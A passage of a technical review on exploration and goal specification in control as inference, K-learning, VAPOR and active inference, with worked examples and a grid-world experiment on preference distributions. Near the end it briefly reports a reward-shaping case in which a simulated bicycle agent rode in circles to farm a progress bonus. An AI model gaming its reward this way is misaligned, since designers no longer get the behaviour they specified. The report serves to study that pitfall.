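*K-learning* is a modification of control as inference that O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, had introduced earlier. For a bandit, it replaces the exponential of the average reward with the average of the exponential:

π(a) ∝ E[exp(βr(a))],

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about r(a). For action 2 the weight is ½ exp(2β) + ½ exp(−2β). With 100 actions and β = 7, this is about 601,000, while the other 99 actions have a combined weight of about 54,000. The agent therefore tries action 2 with probability 0.92. The ordinary soft policy at the same β would try it about once in 54,000 rounds.

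This is the same kind of average that made control as inference overvalue the lottery, but the uncertainty is different. The lottery's outcome is random every time, so an agent that overvalues it keeps losing reward on average. The reward of action 2 is fixed but unknown, so the agent avoids the action after one bad result. O'Donoghue calls uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from chance *aleatoric*. K-learning seeks out only epistemic uncertainty, which disappears as the agent learns.

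K-learning can also calculate β instead of leaving it to the designer. It chooses the β that minimises

(1/β) log Σ E[exp(βr(a))],

with the sum running over actions. This quantity is never below the expected reward of the best action, so minimising it gives the tightest estimate of this form. In the example, the best action pays 1.5 on average (2 or 1 with equal probability), and the lowest estimate is 1.91, at a β of about 7. In their own version, with ε = 0.001, O'Donoghue and colleagues obtained a β of 10.23 and a 0.94 probability of trying action 2. After one trial nothing is uncertain, so the best β becomes infinite and the agent always takes the best action.

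In problems with several steps, K-learning uses a soft Bellman equation with a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + βσ² / (2n(s, a)) + Σ E[P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βK(s, a)), and π(a | s) ∝ exp(βK(s, a)).

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and σ is a constant that also covers uncertainty about the transitions. The bonus shrinks as n grows. Removing it gives soft Q-learning.

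O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence from the true probabilities that each action is best to the K-learning policy. This is a forward KL with the true probabilities as the target, so the policy must give some probability to every action that might be best.

### Tests of K-learning

O'Donoghue and colleagues found that in the bandit with even odds, K-learning had an average regret of at most 2.2, close to Thompson sampling's 2.

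They also tested the algorithms on *DeepSea*, a grid in which the agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. On a 30 by 30 grid, random moves would succeed about once in a billion episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to larger grids, while soft Q-learning's learning time rose steeply. Versions with neural networks showed the same pattern.

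O'Donoghue had compared K-learning with other methods on a noisier DeepSea, averaging five runs. On the 30 by 30 grid, Thompson sampling had 1.54 times K-learning's regret, and an agent that acted at random 5 per cent of the time had 6.12 times K-learning's regret. On a 10 by 10 grid, Thompson sampling did best and K-learning had 1.85 times its regret. Thompson sampling also did best on ordinary bandits when the agent's initial beliefs were accurate. When those beliefs were wrong, Thompson sampling did very poorly and K-learning was affected much less.

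On a broader set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did much worse than the other two methods where exploration mattered. It also did worse on some basic tasks with many actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues think this was because they had tuned its β for DeepSea, which made it take too many random actions on other tasks.

### Which states would the best policy visit?

An agent with correct beliefs about each action can still explore poorly if it uses those beliefs one step at a time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of states. At each state, the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The reward at the last state is either 1 or −1, with equal probability.

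With probability 0.5, moving right is the best action at every state. An agent that draws a new action from this belief at each state will usually leave early. If the chain requires 20 moves, the agent needs about a million episodes on average to reach the end. Its behaviour is also inconsistent, because moving right a few times and then leaving cannot be best in either case.

Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore consider the posterior probability that the optimal policy *visits* a state and takes a given action there. After one move right, the agent takes into account only the possible worlds in which the best policy would have made that move. In all of them the last state gives a reward of 1, so the agent continues to the end. It reaches the end after two episodes on average, because it still leaves at the first state half the time.

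Thompson sampling does this implicitly by keeping the same sampled environment for a whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average occupancy of states and actions equals this posterior exactly. Computing the posterior itself is generally intractable. They approximate it with an optimisation problem called VAPOR, which chooses the occupancy λ that maximises

Σ λ(s, a) × [E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))],

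with the sum also running over time steps. The occupancy must be one that some policy can produce under the average transition probabilities. Here σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward, with an increase to cover unknown transitions. The square root results from choosing a separate β for each state and action. K-learning corresponds approximately to using one β for all of them.

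If the agent is certain of everything, σ is zero and the problem reduces to the linear programme that maximises expected reward. VAPOR thus has no leftover randomness once learning is complete. For the bandit with 100 actions and ε = 0.1, where σ = 2 for action 2, the formula gives probabilities close to the agent's actual beliefs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Other 98 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the action is best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
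| Soft policy, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| K-learning, β = 7 | 0.002 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| VAPOR | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

However, the best strategy tries action 2 with certainty, so matching these beliefs is not the best way to explore. K-learning matches them less closely than VAPOR does but has lower regret in this example, about 1.55 compared with 2.1.

VAPOR's average regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly L√(SAT), where L is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. The average loss per step therefore falls towards zero as T grows. This matches the best known guarantees for Thompson sampling and K-learning. All three guarantees require the agent's initial beliefs about different states and actions to be independent, so they don't cover agents that learn about one state from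 experience in another.

On small grids, VAPOR's occupancy looked similar to the average of 1,000 Thompson samples. VAPOR also learned DeepSea faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. For neural networks, Tarbouriech and colleagues used a looser version, VAPOR-lite, which measures uncertainty by how much ten reward predictors disagree. It solved DeepSea at a depth of 100 within 40,000 episodes, while soft Q-learning reached a depth of only about 14.

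On 57 Atari games, VAPOR-lite matched the peak score of a standard agent in about half as many frames. To match the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus, it needed about two thirds as many. But the designers still had to set the scale of the uncertainty by hand, using 3.0 for DeepSea and 0.005 for Atari.

### Later repairs

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) takes another approach to large problems, turning K-learning into a two-player game. One player improves a neural network policy, and the other adjusts how strongly the agent seeks uncertainty.

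Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, add an "uncertainty variable" to the optimality variable. If u is the probability that this variable equals 1, and E is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the agent plans with the reward

(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × E.

An unfamiliar action thus gets most of its score from E and little from its unreliable reward estimate. On a standard five-state chain, the method earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling. The best earlier method earned 3,465, only slightly less. Ma and Lee also prove that an agent with confidently wrong initial beliefs may settle permanently on the worse of two actions.

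Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, use language models to carry out Thompson sampling. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain, another proposes a hypothesis consistent with that summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word. In a task with random transitions, regret kept growing at a constant rate with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it was comparable to that of ordinary Thompson sampling (both models date from 2024). Performance still declined in larger random environments, where the models planned poorly.

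Active inference makes information gain part of the objective, and *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that regret stays bounded if this term has enough weight. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, without such a correction, control as inference can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. But *Not all uncertainty is alike* gets exploration from optimality variables without a separate bonus, in a bandit whose rewards drift over time. Its method keeps a full distribution over each action's hidden state and gives more weight to states that make future success likely. Optimality variables can therefore support exploration if the calculation includes the agent's beliefs and not just its average estimates.

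### What the criticism leaves intact

Control as inference grew out of optimal control, where the agent knows the dynamics and rewards and only has to compute a good policy. Rawat describes it as "computation, not statistical inference". On this reading, the probability that an action is optimal is used to calculate a policy and need not match anyone's beliefs. The bandit is not an objection to that use, because an agent that knew action 2 gave a reward of 2 would choose it almost every time at high β.

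O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that these algorithms perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and are easy to implement and combine with neural networks. Levine's four-legged robot, for example, gets useful feedback from almost any movement, so random variation may be enough for it to learn. But in DeepSea, almost every random sequence of moves misses the reward and gives the agent no hint of where to find it.

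## Matching a preferred distribution over states

Control as inference, KL control and K-learning all use the exponential of reward to make better actions or outcomes more probable. Active inference instead uses the exponential of reward to define a preference distribution C over states. The agent predicts the distribution over states that each plan would produce and picks the plan whose prediction is closest to C. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when such an agent also maximizes reward. Their agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards from the start, so it has nothing to explore.

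### The score of a plan

Active inference gives each plan a score called its *expected free energy*, G, and lower scores are better. If the agent can see the state, G is the KL divergence from the predicted sequence of states to the preferred one:

G(plan) = KL(Q(s₁, …, sₙ | plan) || C(s₁, …, sₙ)).

If states are hidden, G has another term for the ambiguity of observations. For observed states, G splits into expected reward and entropy, as the divergence did for a single step:

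G(plan) = −β E_Q[total reward] − H[Q] + n log Z.

The last term is the same for every plan of n steps.

In the lottery, the gamble's expected reward is 0.2 lower than the safe action's, but its outcome has 0.50 nats of entropy, while the safe action's outcome has none.

| β | G of safe action | G of lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.70 | Lottery |
| 1 | 3.07 | 2.77 | Lottery |
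| 2.5 | 7.50 | 7.50 | Nearly indifferent |
| 5 | 15.0 | 15.5 | Safe |
| 10 | 30.0 | 31.5 | Safe |

The agent gambles as long as the weighted loss of expected reward, 0.2β, is smaller than 0.50, so it stops gambling when β reaches about 2.5.

Unlike exact control as inference, the matching agent uses the true odds and stops gambling as β rises. It also avoids disastrous losses. If losing paid −1000, C would assign it very little probability compared with the other outcomes, and the agent would refuse the lottery at any β above about 0.0006.

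Da Costa and colleagues call this divergence "risk" and associate minimising it with risk-averse decisions in economics. In the lottery, minimising it has the opposite effect. If two plans have the same expected reward, the agent picks the one with the less predictable result.

The entropy is over outcomes, not actions, so adding a second, identical button for the safe option does not change how often the agent gambles. The same addition made a maximum-entropy agent gamble less.

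The agent's choice can depend on how the designer lists the outcomes. Suppose losing tickets come in ten colours, all equally likely and worth nothing, and the designer counts each colour as a separate state. The entropy of the lottery rises from 0.50 to 2.34 nats, and the agent now gambles at any β below 11.7. To undo this, the designer would have to divide the original preference for losing among the ten colours instead of giving each colour the full weight.

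### Large values of β

With |S| states and n steps, entropy cannot exceed n log |S|, while the reward term grows in proportion to β. If a plan falls short of the best expected reward by any amount, a large enough β makes the shortfall outweigh any difference in entropy. Matching therefore agrees with maximising expected reward in the limit of large β, apart from ties.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the limiting agent as choosing the plan that puts the most probability on the highest-reward states. The lottery is a counterexample to that description, though not to their proof. Only the lottery can lead to the winning state, which has the highest reward, but the limiting agent takes the safe action because that action has the higher expected reward.

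A designer also cannot produce the limiting agent by setting β to infinity. C would then give the win a probability of 1 and every other state 0. Each action can lead to a state with zero probability under C, so both would have infinite divergence and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The result holds for agents with larger and larger finite values of β.

### What goes wrong when plans are added up

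A policy is *Bellman optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. To choose an action, the standard active inference scheme works as follows:

1. Compute G for every plan.
2. Give each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).
3. For each possible first action, add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with it.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

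If only one step remains, each plan is a single action, so there is nothing to add up. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the scheme is then Bellman optimal in the limit of large β. With two or more steps remaining, it can fail, for two reasons.

The first error is that the sum includes plans that nobody would carry out. In a deterministic world all the entropies are zero, so the standard scheme adds up the same weights as marginal inference and has the same error. In the earlier example, action A leads to a choice between rewards of 2 and 0, and action B leads to a choice between two rewards of 1.5. At β = 1, the scheme ranks B above A. Above a β of about 1.2, the plan worth 2 dominates the sum and the scheme ranks A first. This kind of error disappears as β goes to infinity.

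The second does not, because it comes from using fixed plans. Suppose the agent can either take a sure reward of 0.7 or join the earlier coin game, which is worth 1 to an agent that names the side it sees but only 0.5 to one with a fixed plan. As β grows, the standard scheme settles on the sure 0.7. When β is below about 3.5, it joins the game, but only because the coin toss makes the future less predictable.

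Replanning after each step does not help here, because at large β the agent never joins in the first place.

### Sophisticated inference

In 2021 Friston, Da Costa and three co-authors published a recursive scheme called *sophisticated inference*. It begins with the last decision and scores each action in each state by a one-step divergence. For earlier decisions it adds the expected score of the best action in the next state:

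G(a | s) = KL(Q(s′ | s, a) || C(s′)) + E[min G(a′ | s′)],

where the minimum is over the next action a′. In the coin game, the best last action is to name the side that the agent sees. Joining is therefore worth 1, and the agent joins at every β.

Dividing this equation by −β and letting β grow makes the entropy term vanish. This leaves, apart from a constant, the expected reward of the next state plus the best expected reward from there on. That is the Bellman equation, so the scheme becomes backward induction. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps.

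Both results extend to hidden states if the agent's beliefs about those states are exact. The published algorithm usually approximates these beliefs to save computation, but Da Costa and colleagues still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward-maximising tasks. They base this prediction on the theorems, and its accuracy will depend on how good the approximations are.

### Matching compared with a fixed reward

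The entropy term might seem to be just another reward. For the agents described so far, it is. If the transition probabilities are known, the entropy of a path under a fixed plan is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on the current state and action. The same is true of the recursive scheme. Sophisticated inference therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser that receives

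E[R(s′)] + (1/β) H[P(s′ | s, a)]

for taking action a in state s. At β = 1, this reward is 1 for the safe action and 1.30 for the lottery.

The equivalence no longer holds if the score applies to a whole policy and depends on how often the policy visits each state. Suppose C assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two rooms, and the agent goes to one of them.

| Policy | KL divergence from C | Expected reward if each room pays 1 |
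|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.69 | 1 |
| Left 90 per cent of the time | 0.37 | 1 |
| Left half the time | 0 | 1 |

No fixed reward for the two rooms can make the even split the only best policy. The expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rooms' rewards, so it cannot exceed the reward of the better room. If the rooms have equal rewards, all three policies have the same expected reward. The KL divergence is not such an average, because it depends on the logarithm of how often the agent visits each room.

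Scoring each deterministic plan separately does not capture this advantage either. "Go left" and "go right" both have a G of 0.69. The agent might break the tie at random and so divide its visits evenly, but its objective does not favour that over always going left.

*State marginal matching* scores the whole policy. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) trains a policy so that the states it visits follow a target distribution, which represents the designer's beliefs about the tasks the agent may face later.

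*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes the general distinction in terms of the *occupancy measure* d(s, a), how often a policy is in state s and takes action a. Expected reward is Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), a linear function of d. In a *convex MDP*, the objective is instead to minimise a convex function of d, such as its KL divergence from a target distribution.

Geometry explains why this changes the best policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the possible occupancy measures form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, and some deterministic policy is therefore optimal. The KL divergence is convex, and a convex function can have its minimum in the interior. In the two rooms, the shape is a line with "always left"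 and "always right" at its ends, and the KL divergence is lowest in the middle.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) therefore warns that such an objective may have no equivalent fixed reward that depends only on the state and action. Adding information to the state can sometimes make such a reward possible. For example, if the agent makes many visits and the state records which room it was in last, a reward for changing rooms will make it alternate and so divide its time evenly.

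Matching is still manageable as a computation. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that imitating an expert by minimising the KL divergence between occupancy measures is a convex problem, although optimising a policy directly is generally not. One way to solve convex MDPs is to use a reward that changes. In the method that *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) describes, each round trains a policy on a new reward, the negative gradient of the objective at the average occupancy so far. For KL matching over states, this reward is, up to a constant,

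log C(s) − log d(s).

If the agent has gone left 90 per cent of the time, the reward is now −0.59 in the left room and 1.61 in the right room, so the next policy goes right. The average occupancy converges to the target, although individual policies may keep switching. Reward is therefore enough to match the target on average, provided it depends on what the agent has already done.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) presents state marginal matching as equivalent to active inference with policies that react to the state. But the derivation replaces the overall probability of being in a state at some time with its probability given the previous state and action. In the two-room example, the action determines the room, so after this replacement every policy scores 0.69 and mixing no longer helps.

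To save computation, Da Costa and colleagues suggest scoring each time step separately and adding up the divergences. This shortcut in the standard scheme also changes the objective, because it can count the same uncertainty many times. Suppose the result of the lottery lasts for ten steps and pays its reward at each one. The expected reward is now 10 for the safe action and 8 for the gamble, while the entropy of the whole path is still 0.50 nats. An agent with the exact score stops gambling when β reaches 0.25. An agent using the shortcut counts the 0.50 nats ten times and keeps gambling until β reaches 2.5.

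### Whether preferences should be matched

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, ask whether a desired distribution is a good way to express preferences at all. An agent could try to reproduce the distribution, or it could simply choose actions that lead to outcomes with a high desired probability. Their example has three outcomes with desired probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Action 1 always produces the first outcome. Action 2 produces the second or the third with equal probability. Their formulas give the following choices:

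| Method | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a goal from the desired distribution, then infer the action | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Condition on success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft choice by expected reward | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Soft choice by KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The reward in the third row is the logarithm of the desired probability. Action 1 has the higher expected reward (−1.10 against −1.24), but action 2 has half the divergence (0.55 against 1.10) because it spreads its probability over two desired outcomes. Later versions of active inference can switch the choice back to action 1 if observations are ambiguous.

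Gottwald and Braun also argue that the principles of inference do not determine how an agent should combine a desired distribution C with its model of the world. One proposal multiplies the model by C, which is a form of control as inference. Another builds the divergence into the prior probabilities of actions. The two proposals lead to different behaviour from the same C, so the decision to match C is an extra assumption about the agent's purpose.

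That assumption is most harmful when the agent could do better than its target. Suppose a railway's planning software has a target of 95 per cent of trains on time and 5 per cent late. A matching planner would choose a signalling system that delays one train in twenty, which has a divergence of zero from this target, over one that never delays a train, which has a divergence of 0.05.

One reply is that the target was badly written. A target of 99.9 per cent would give the perfect system a divergence of 0.001 and the unreliable one 0.15. More generally, the objection weakens as β grows, because matching then agrees with maximising expected reward. But an agent with a large β behaves like a reward maximiser, so this reply does not defend matching itself. The designer must also know roughly how large β has to be, which depends on the entropies and reward gaps of the available plans.

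Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) defend matching more directly in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. They call minimising cross-entropy an *evidence objective* and minimising the KL divergence a *divergence objective*. In a simulation where the desired distribution had two peaks, optimising the evidence objective produced a single sharp spike at the higher peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. They argue that the entropy term behind this difference also makes an agent seek information when states are hidden, and that doing so can be worth some lost reward in a complex or changing environment.

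Millidge and colleagues also use matching to explain a puzzle in human behaviour. If one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time, a habit called *probability matching*. This mixture pays off in only 82 per cent of rounds, while always choosing the first option would pay off in 90 per cent. They accept that matching does worse in simple, unchanging tasks like this one, but suggest that it may not be merely irrational.

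This explanation depends heavily on the desired distribution. If that distribution covers only whether the person gets a reward, a matching agent would choose the second option a tenth of the time only if the desired probability of reward happened to be 0.82. If the desired probability were 0.9 or higher, the agent would always choose the first option. A desired distribution over the choices themselves could produce the 90–10 split, but it would then contain the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

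Gottwald and Braun also offer a more sympathetic reading, in which a broad target could describe a *satisficing* decision-maker, who accepts a wide range of outcomes and does not search for the best. But accepting a range of outcomes is a weaker requirement than matching a distribution over them. Someone content with either of two rooms has no reason to visit both, whereas a policy that matches an even distribution over the rooms must sometimes visit each.

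For some tasks, though, matching is what the designer wants. An exploring robot should cover the whole area, and an imitator should do each thing about as often as the expert does. The idea of exceeding such a target makes little sense, so the railway objection does not apply.

### Desired outcomes as a way to specify goals

Supporters of active inference sometimes say that specifying a desired outcome is more natural than specifying a reward. To send a robot to a certain spot, one only has to describe what its sensors should register there. A reinforcement learner would have to wander until it found the spot and received a reward before it could learn to go back.

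This comparison changes both how the goal is stated and what the robot knows. The first robot plans with a model of its surroundings, while the second has no model and learns by trial and error. A robot with a map can plan a route to the spot whether its goal is a desired outcome or a reward of 1 for arriving, and a robot without a map has to explore in either case. Da Costa and colleagues compare the two ways of stating a goal using an agent that has the same knowledge under both, and taking a logarithm converts one into the other.

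A preference distribution needs a probability for every state, not just the desired one. If all the other states had probability zero, any plan with a chance of failure would have infinite divergence, and the agent could not tell a careful plan from a reckless one. The designer therefore has to specify, as with a reward function, how much worse it is for the robot to fall down the stairs than to stop a metre short.

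In some cases, probabilities are harder to choose than rewards. The lottery's rewards of 1, 4 and 0 could be sums of money. At β = 1, the equivalent preferences are 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, and few people would arrive at those numbers by thinking about what they want. These probabilities also depend on how the designer lists the states. If losing tickets came in ten colours, each with the same reward of 0, the preference for winning would fall to 0.81.

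Researchers often do not use the supposed advantage. Standard reinforcement learning environments come with a reward function that someone has already written, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that active inference agents run in these environments commonly take their preferences from the reward signal, which they treat as the observation they should obtain.

The claim is more convincing when a goal is about proportions. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) lists three sources of target distributions in earlier work: uniform distributions for exploration, sketches that designers script by hand, and expert data. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) used hand-designed targets to train simulated robots, including some for the position of an arm's tip. These targets take less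 work to produce than expert demonstrations, and they need not be exactly achievable, since the policy only has to come as close as it can. A designer can express a goal such as "cover the table evenly" directly as a distribution over positions, whereas a fixed reward for each position cannot single out even coverage.

A target distribution over states can fail to determine the behaviour. The 2019 paper points out that two different policies can visit the same states equally often. For example, a robot that circles a table clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise match the same distribution over positions, so a designer who cares about the direction has to include it in the state.

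## One goal written four ways: a grid-world experiment

A designer who wants an agent to reach a certain place must also choose probabilities for all the other places, and can let these probabilities change as the agent moves. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (December 2025), Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested how much these choices matter by giving active inference agents the same goal, the far corner of a 3 × 3 grid, expressed as four different preference distributions. Unlike Da Costa and colleagues' agent, these agents had to learn where each move would take them.

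### Four preference distributions

A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on one cell. A *soft* preference spreads the probability over the grid, giving less to cells further from that cell. Distance is measured as *Manhattan distance*, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells.

Either kind can stay fixed for a whole episode or change at every step. Torresan and colleagues call the changing version *goal shaping*, because it marks out a path. The preferred cell after one move is next to the start, the preferred cell after two moves is one step further, and so on to the far corner. With a fixed preference, the far corner is the preferred cell at every step, including early steps when the agent could not have reached it.

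| | Fixed | Changing at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Nearly all probability on the far corner | Nearly all probability on the next cell of one path |
| Soft | Probability spread around the far corner | Probability spread around the next cell of one path |

Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes. An episode had five time steps and four moves, since the agents did not act at the last step. Four moves are just enough to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. With four directions, there are 4⁴ = 256 plans, and the six that succeed move right twice and down twice in some order. The agents could see which cell they were in, and a move from a given cell always had the same result. They did not remember their past moves, so they had to infer them from what they had seen.

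### How the agents chose a move

At each step, the agents gave every plan a probability proportional to exp(−G − F). G is the plan's expected free energy. Its largest part was the KL divergence from predicted to preferred positions, summed over the remaining steps, and it also included a small novelty term that favours plans that would help the agent learn about its environment. F is the variational free energy of the agent's beliefs under the plan, which is high if the plan does not fit what the agent has seen or if the agent cannot predict where the plan leads.

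As in the standard active inference scheme, the agents then added up the probabilities of all the plans starting with each possible next move and took the move with the highest total, even if the most probable single plan started differently. For example, suppose each of the six successful plans has a probability of 0.05, one failing plan that starts by going left has 0.10, and the other 249 plans share the remaining 0.60 equally. The failing plan is the most probable, but three of the successful plans start by going right and three by going down, so the totals are 0.30 for right, 0.30 for down, 0.25 for left and 0.15 for up. The agent therefore starts by going right or down, both of which are correct.

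Adding up the probabilities of plans mostly helped here, although it can favour the wrong move. Only the agents with hard, shaped goals clearly identified a successful plan as the most probable, but the other agents usually reached the corner too.

### Success and learning

Agents with hard, shaped goals learned fastest, and from episode 8 onwards all ten reached the corner every time. With soft, shaped goals, the main phase of learning lasted until about episode 17, and at least one agent failed in several later episodes.

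Without shaping, both groups improved at first and then got much worse around episode 50, though the drop was smaller for the agents with hard goals. Both groups recovered quickly, and at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeded in most of the remaining episodes.

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), found a similar drop on the same grid with a fixed preference. It compared agents that had to infer their past moves with agents that remembered them. One type first reached a 100 per cent success rate in episode 38 and the other in episode 37, but both later fell below 50 per cent in some episodes. Since the drop affected both types, forgetting past moves cannot be its main cause.

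Torresan and colleagues report that, without shaping, agents with soft goals spent 15 per cent of all time steps in the goal cell and agents with hard goals spent 14.2 per cent. An agent cannot reach that cell before the fifth and last step of an episode, so one that always succeeded would score 20 per cent. The figures therefore correspond to success in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents in each group, a gap of four percentage points is weak evidence that soft goals work better.

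The shaped agents learned less about the grid because they settled on one successful path and had little experience of other moves. The unshaped agents found all six paths and learned more about where moves lead. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if an obstacle blocked one of the paths, but they did not test this.

### Why unfamiliar plans look good

The drop near episode 50 happened because agents with fixed preferences gave good (low) scores to failing plans that they had rarely tried. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. If an agent knows exactly which cell it will be in, the KL divergence for that step is minus the logarithm of the cell's preference, which is 0.08 for the goal and 4.61 for any other cell. A known successful path passes through three other cells before it reaches the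 goal, so its score is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.9.

If the agent has no idea where another plan leads, it gives each of the nine cells a probability of 1/9 at every step. The cross-entropy is 4.10 per step, and subtracting the entropy of the agent's prediction, 2.20, leaves 1.91. Over four steps, this plan scores 7.6, so the agent rates it above a plan that it knows will succeed.

The entropy term causes this mistake. Without it, the unfamiliar plan would score 16.4, while the successful path would still score 13.9 because its predictions have no entropy. An agent that minimised cross-entropy, and so maximised expected reward, would rank the two plans correctly.

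The same calculation works for all four kinds of preference. In the table below, a soft preference shrinks by a factor of 2.7 with each extra step of distance, and the shaped preferences mark a path along two sides of the grid.

| Preference | Known successful path | Unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, fixed | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Soft, fixed | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Soft, shaped | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Hard, shaped | 0.3 | 7.6 |

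Only the hard, shaped preference ranks the successful path first, because the path matches it almost perfectly at every step. No definite path can match a soft preference that closely, since the agent can be in only one cell at a time. In the experiment, too, a successful plan had both the lowest G and the lowest F only when the goals were hard and shaped. In the unshaped agents, F was high for the unfamiliar plans, which partly offset their good scores, but some of these plans still became more probable than successful ones.

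This may also explain the timing of the drop. At the start of training every plan is unfamiliar, so no plan scores much better than the others. As the agent learns where the successful paths lead, its predictions for them sharpen and their scores worsen, while plans it has rarely tried keep their good scores. In the unshaped agents, the KL divergences rose for about the first 60 episodes and then levelled off.

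When an agent follows an unfamiliar plan, it learns where the plan leads, and the plan loses its advantage. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore, separate from the novelty term. The advantage disappears because the grid is deterministic. If a plan's results were truly random, the agent might keep choosing it, as a matching agent does with the lottery.

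Torresan and colleagues suggest that softer preferences can limit the problem, but the calculation supports this only in part. Flattening the distribution makes the problem worse. The unfamiliar plan is ahead by 6.3 with the hard preference and would be ahead by 8.8 with a uniform one. Giving cells near the goal more probability than distant ones helps, because a path then gets some credit for approaching the goal. A preference graded by distance ranks the known path first once it puts a probability of about 0.975 on the goal. If the other cells all have the same probability, each must be below about one in seven million for the known path to rank first.

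The short episodes also contribute to the problem. The agents had exactly as many moves as they needed to reach the goal, so even a successful agent spent only one step there. With eight moves, an agent that could stay at the goal after arriving would spend five steps there. The successful plan would then score 14.2, and the unfamiliar one 15.2. But eight moves would also raise the number of plans from 256 to 65,536, which is one reason experiments of this kind stay small. This experiment used nine cells, fully visible positions and ten agents per group, so it shows that the effect exists, but not how often it would matter in larger or partly hidden environments.

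### Comparison with reward shaping

Torresan and colleagues compare hard preferences with sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, and soft preferences with dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the hard preference in the example corresponds exactly to a reward that is 4.5 higher at the goal than anywhere else, and the soft preference to a reward that falls by 1 with each step away from the goal.

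Sparse rewards usually slow learning because the agent first has to find the goal by chance. The agents with hard goals already had the goal's location, which may be why hard and soft goals gave such similar results without shaping.

Goal shaping resembles *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards the real reward. The agent may learn to collect the extra rewards instead. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle received a bonus for making progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

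In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping does not change which policies are best if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here, F is a reward, not the free energy of a plan. Φ is the *potential*, a function that estimates how good each state is, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, moving away from the goal loses exactly as much as moving back gains, so riding in circles earns no net reward. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state.

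Goal shaping does not have this form, and it does change which plans are best. Suppose the potential on the 3 × 3 grid is minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1. Each of the six successful paths then earns a total bonus of 4, so they remain equally good. A hard, shaped preference, by contrast, favours one of them. If it marks the path that goes right twice and then down twice, the path that goes down twice and then right twice matches it only at the goal. This second path scores 13.9, worse than an unfamiliar plan, although it also reaches the goal. Milestone bonuses have a similar effect, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even one the agent can collect only once may change which trajectories it prefers.

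The guarantee covers only which policies are best, and a badly chosen potential may not help. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agents could see only part of the grid. The table gives results for the larger of two fields of view, with ten training runs for each type of shaping.

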